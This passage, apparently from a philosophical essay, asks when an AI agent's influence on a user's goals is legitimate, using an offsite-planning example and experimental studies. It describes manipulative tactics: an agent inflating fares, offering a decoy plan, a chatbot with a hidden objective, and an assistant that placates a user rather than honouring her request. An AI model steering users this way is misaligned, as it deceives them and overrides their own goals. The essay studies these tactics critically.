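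A change of goal prompted by an inaccurate preview can still be the user's own. If the agent quotes an outdated fare in good faith, and the manager would also have given up Lisbon at the true price, the mistake didn't change the decision. The agent can check by correcting the figure and asking whether the manager still wants the local day.

### Other options to compare

A manager who sees the best Lisbon plan beside a local one can tell what they would be giving up, which makes it harder for an agent to steer them by describing only the plan it prefers. Yet in the study by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot pushed it, even though four fifths of the books were unsponsored. An agent could also make the local plan look better by offering a Lisbon plan with a flight at five in the morning. Whether the change of goal is the user's own depends on whether the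 options include the best available version of their original goal.

An agent that offers alternatives to every settled point may also leave users with less control over their goals. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are useful partly because people don't constantly reconsider them. A manager who has settled on Lisbon can tell the team, arrange cover for the absences and think about something else. Reopening the question takes effort and may upset plans that other people have made around it.

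On Bratman's account, it can still be reasonable to reconsider an intention when circumstances differ from those the person expected. Flights that take more than half the budget are an example. If the manager reconsiders for that reason, the change looks like their own. It would look less so if the agent had merely kept bringing up the local venue. This distinction doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent that gains from steering can nearly always find some difficulty with the original plan.

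### Accepting how the change came about

Some influence works only while it is hidden, so we could ask whether the user would keep the new goal after a full explanation of how they came to have it. A manager who learned that the agent had inflated the fares would probably be angry and switch back to Lisbon. If the agent had instead listed the true fares first because they were the largest cost, the manager would probably not mind learning this and would keep the new goal.

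Salvi and colleagues came close to testing this. People chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books the researchers had promoted. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. Only 30 to 39 percent had kept their book at first, so this was a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. Most of the rest did not change their choice.

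However, the drop was just as large among people who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels while they shopped. They already knew that the chatbot was promoting books, so some of them may have reacted to the debriefing itself rather than to new information. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were on average no worse than the others. People might find it harder to accept the influence if a company had promoted the books it most wanted to get rid of.

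An explanation may help more while the influence is still happening. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation and explains what hidden incentive they might serve. All 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Among those who had the interface, beliefs moved 78 percent less towards that objective. These participants also thought less of the chatbot, which was reasonable in this case, but the study doesn't show whether the interface would also make people distrust an honest agent.

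A deeper problem is that the influence itself may cause the user's acceptance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of what the assistant did, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

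Philosophers who study changing values disagree about whether the earlier or later self should decide. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people value in ways they can't foresee, so the earlier self can't judge. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed giving weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves.

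The worked example shows why an agent couldn't simply adopt a weighting of this kind. Suppose the managers who switch now value a local day at 1 and a Lisbon trip at 0.4, the reverse of before. If w is the weight on a manager's first standard, the expected values are

Stay with Lisbon: 0.50w + 0.20(1 − w)

Switch to a local day: 0.38w + 0.95(1 − w)

Switching scores higher unless w, the weight given to the old self, is above about 0.86, because the new self, which the agent created, is so easy to satisfy. Pettigrew was writing about people who choose for themselves. To apply his idea to an agent, we would have to give less weight to a self that the agent had produced by improper means, and we would still need to know which means are improper.

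It may be better to ask for consent before the change. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work towards a value they only partly grasp, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love the music. They can't yet give the full reasons for the change, but they have set out to make it. Similarly, a manager who asks the agent to "surprise me with something better than our usual offsite" has invited it to influence the goal, while one who asks for two days in Lisbon hasn't. An offsite rarely transforms anyone, so this matters more for agents that coach or advise the same person over months.

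### A goal that lasts

If the manager still wants a local day next week, the change is less likely to be a passing mood produced by the preview's layout. Waiting is a useful check because the coherence shifts in the job-offer experiments mostly faded. It also fits Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement, which involves evaluating a change from a later standpoint.

Improper influence can also last. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants received an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it positively or gave a balanced account. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If we counted every lasting change as legitimate, we would approve manipulation whenever its effects lasted.

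A short-lived change may also be genuine. The manager might want a local day this year because fares are high, and Lisbon again next year when they fall. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with people whose moral judgments shift over time, argues that we need to know why a preference changed before deciding how to treat it. An AI system might give more weight to recent answers if the change is legitimate, but should smooth out the variation if it is random. How long a change lasts can help show whether it is random, but is little evidence of whether someone caused it improperly.

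There is also a practical limit, because the manager holds the offsite only once, and it may be over before anyone knows whether the new preference has lasted.

### A way back

Letting users return to their first goal limits the harm from any steering and protects them from honest mistakes. The agent can offer this without knowing why they changed their mind. Saving the Lisbon plan fits Kanwal and Tran's rule about keeping options open.

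The weakness is that people may not use the option to ask for changes. Everyone who received Yang's suspension letter could ask for changes before sending it, and anyone who pointed out that it should announce a cancellation would have got the right letter. Only 7 of the 60 sent a cancellation, while 45 sent the suspension letter and 8 sent nothing.

The user also needs enough time to return to the old plan. If the agent releases the hotel rooms and the fares rise overnight, the manager can no longer have the old plan, even though it is still on the screen. The agent should say when each option expires.

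A change of goal can be the user's own even if they can't reverse it, because reversibility affects the consequences of a change, not its origin. A manager who reads the true fares, thinks it over and pays a non-refundable deposit on a local venue has still made their own decision. Reversibility is better treated as protection for cases where the other tests are inconclusive.

### No preview is neutral

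A critic might object that these tests assume a neutral preview that would leave the user's goal alone. Kanwal and Tran deny that such a preview exists, since any design makes some actions easier than others. A preview also has to put something first, and position can matter. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, found that an AI summary shifted attitudes more at the top of a results page than in the middle. Its position made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

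Withholding the preview doesn't solve this, since a manager who never sees the fares may go on wanting Lisbon only because nobody mentioned them. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing, so by definition silence has no influence. They acknowledge that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice. Reporting the true fares counts as influence if the alternative is that the manager gets no information, but it might not if the manager would have looked up the flights without help and found the same prices.

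The second baseline seems fairer when an agent has taken over the search. Before agents, the person who booked the flights saw the price while searching. If the agent books them without showing the price, it removes something that used to inform the decision.

Every preview does have some influence, but that doesn't make all previews equally acceptable. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot wasn't neutral when it only placed sponsored books first, but it swayed people far less than when it tried to persuade them.

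Developers therefore still have to decide what a preview should emphasise, and they can require the emphasis to have a reason that the agent could give the user. The agent can put the flights first because they take more than half of the manager's budget. If it also finds local days easier to book, it can tell the manager that half of its Lisbon trips fall through and let the manager decide how much that matters.
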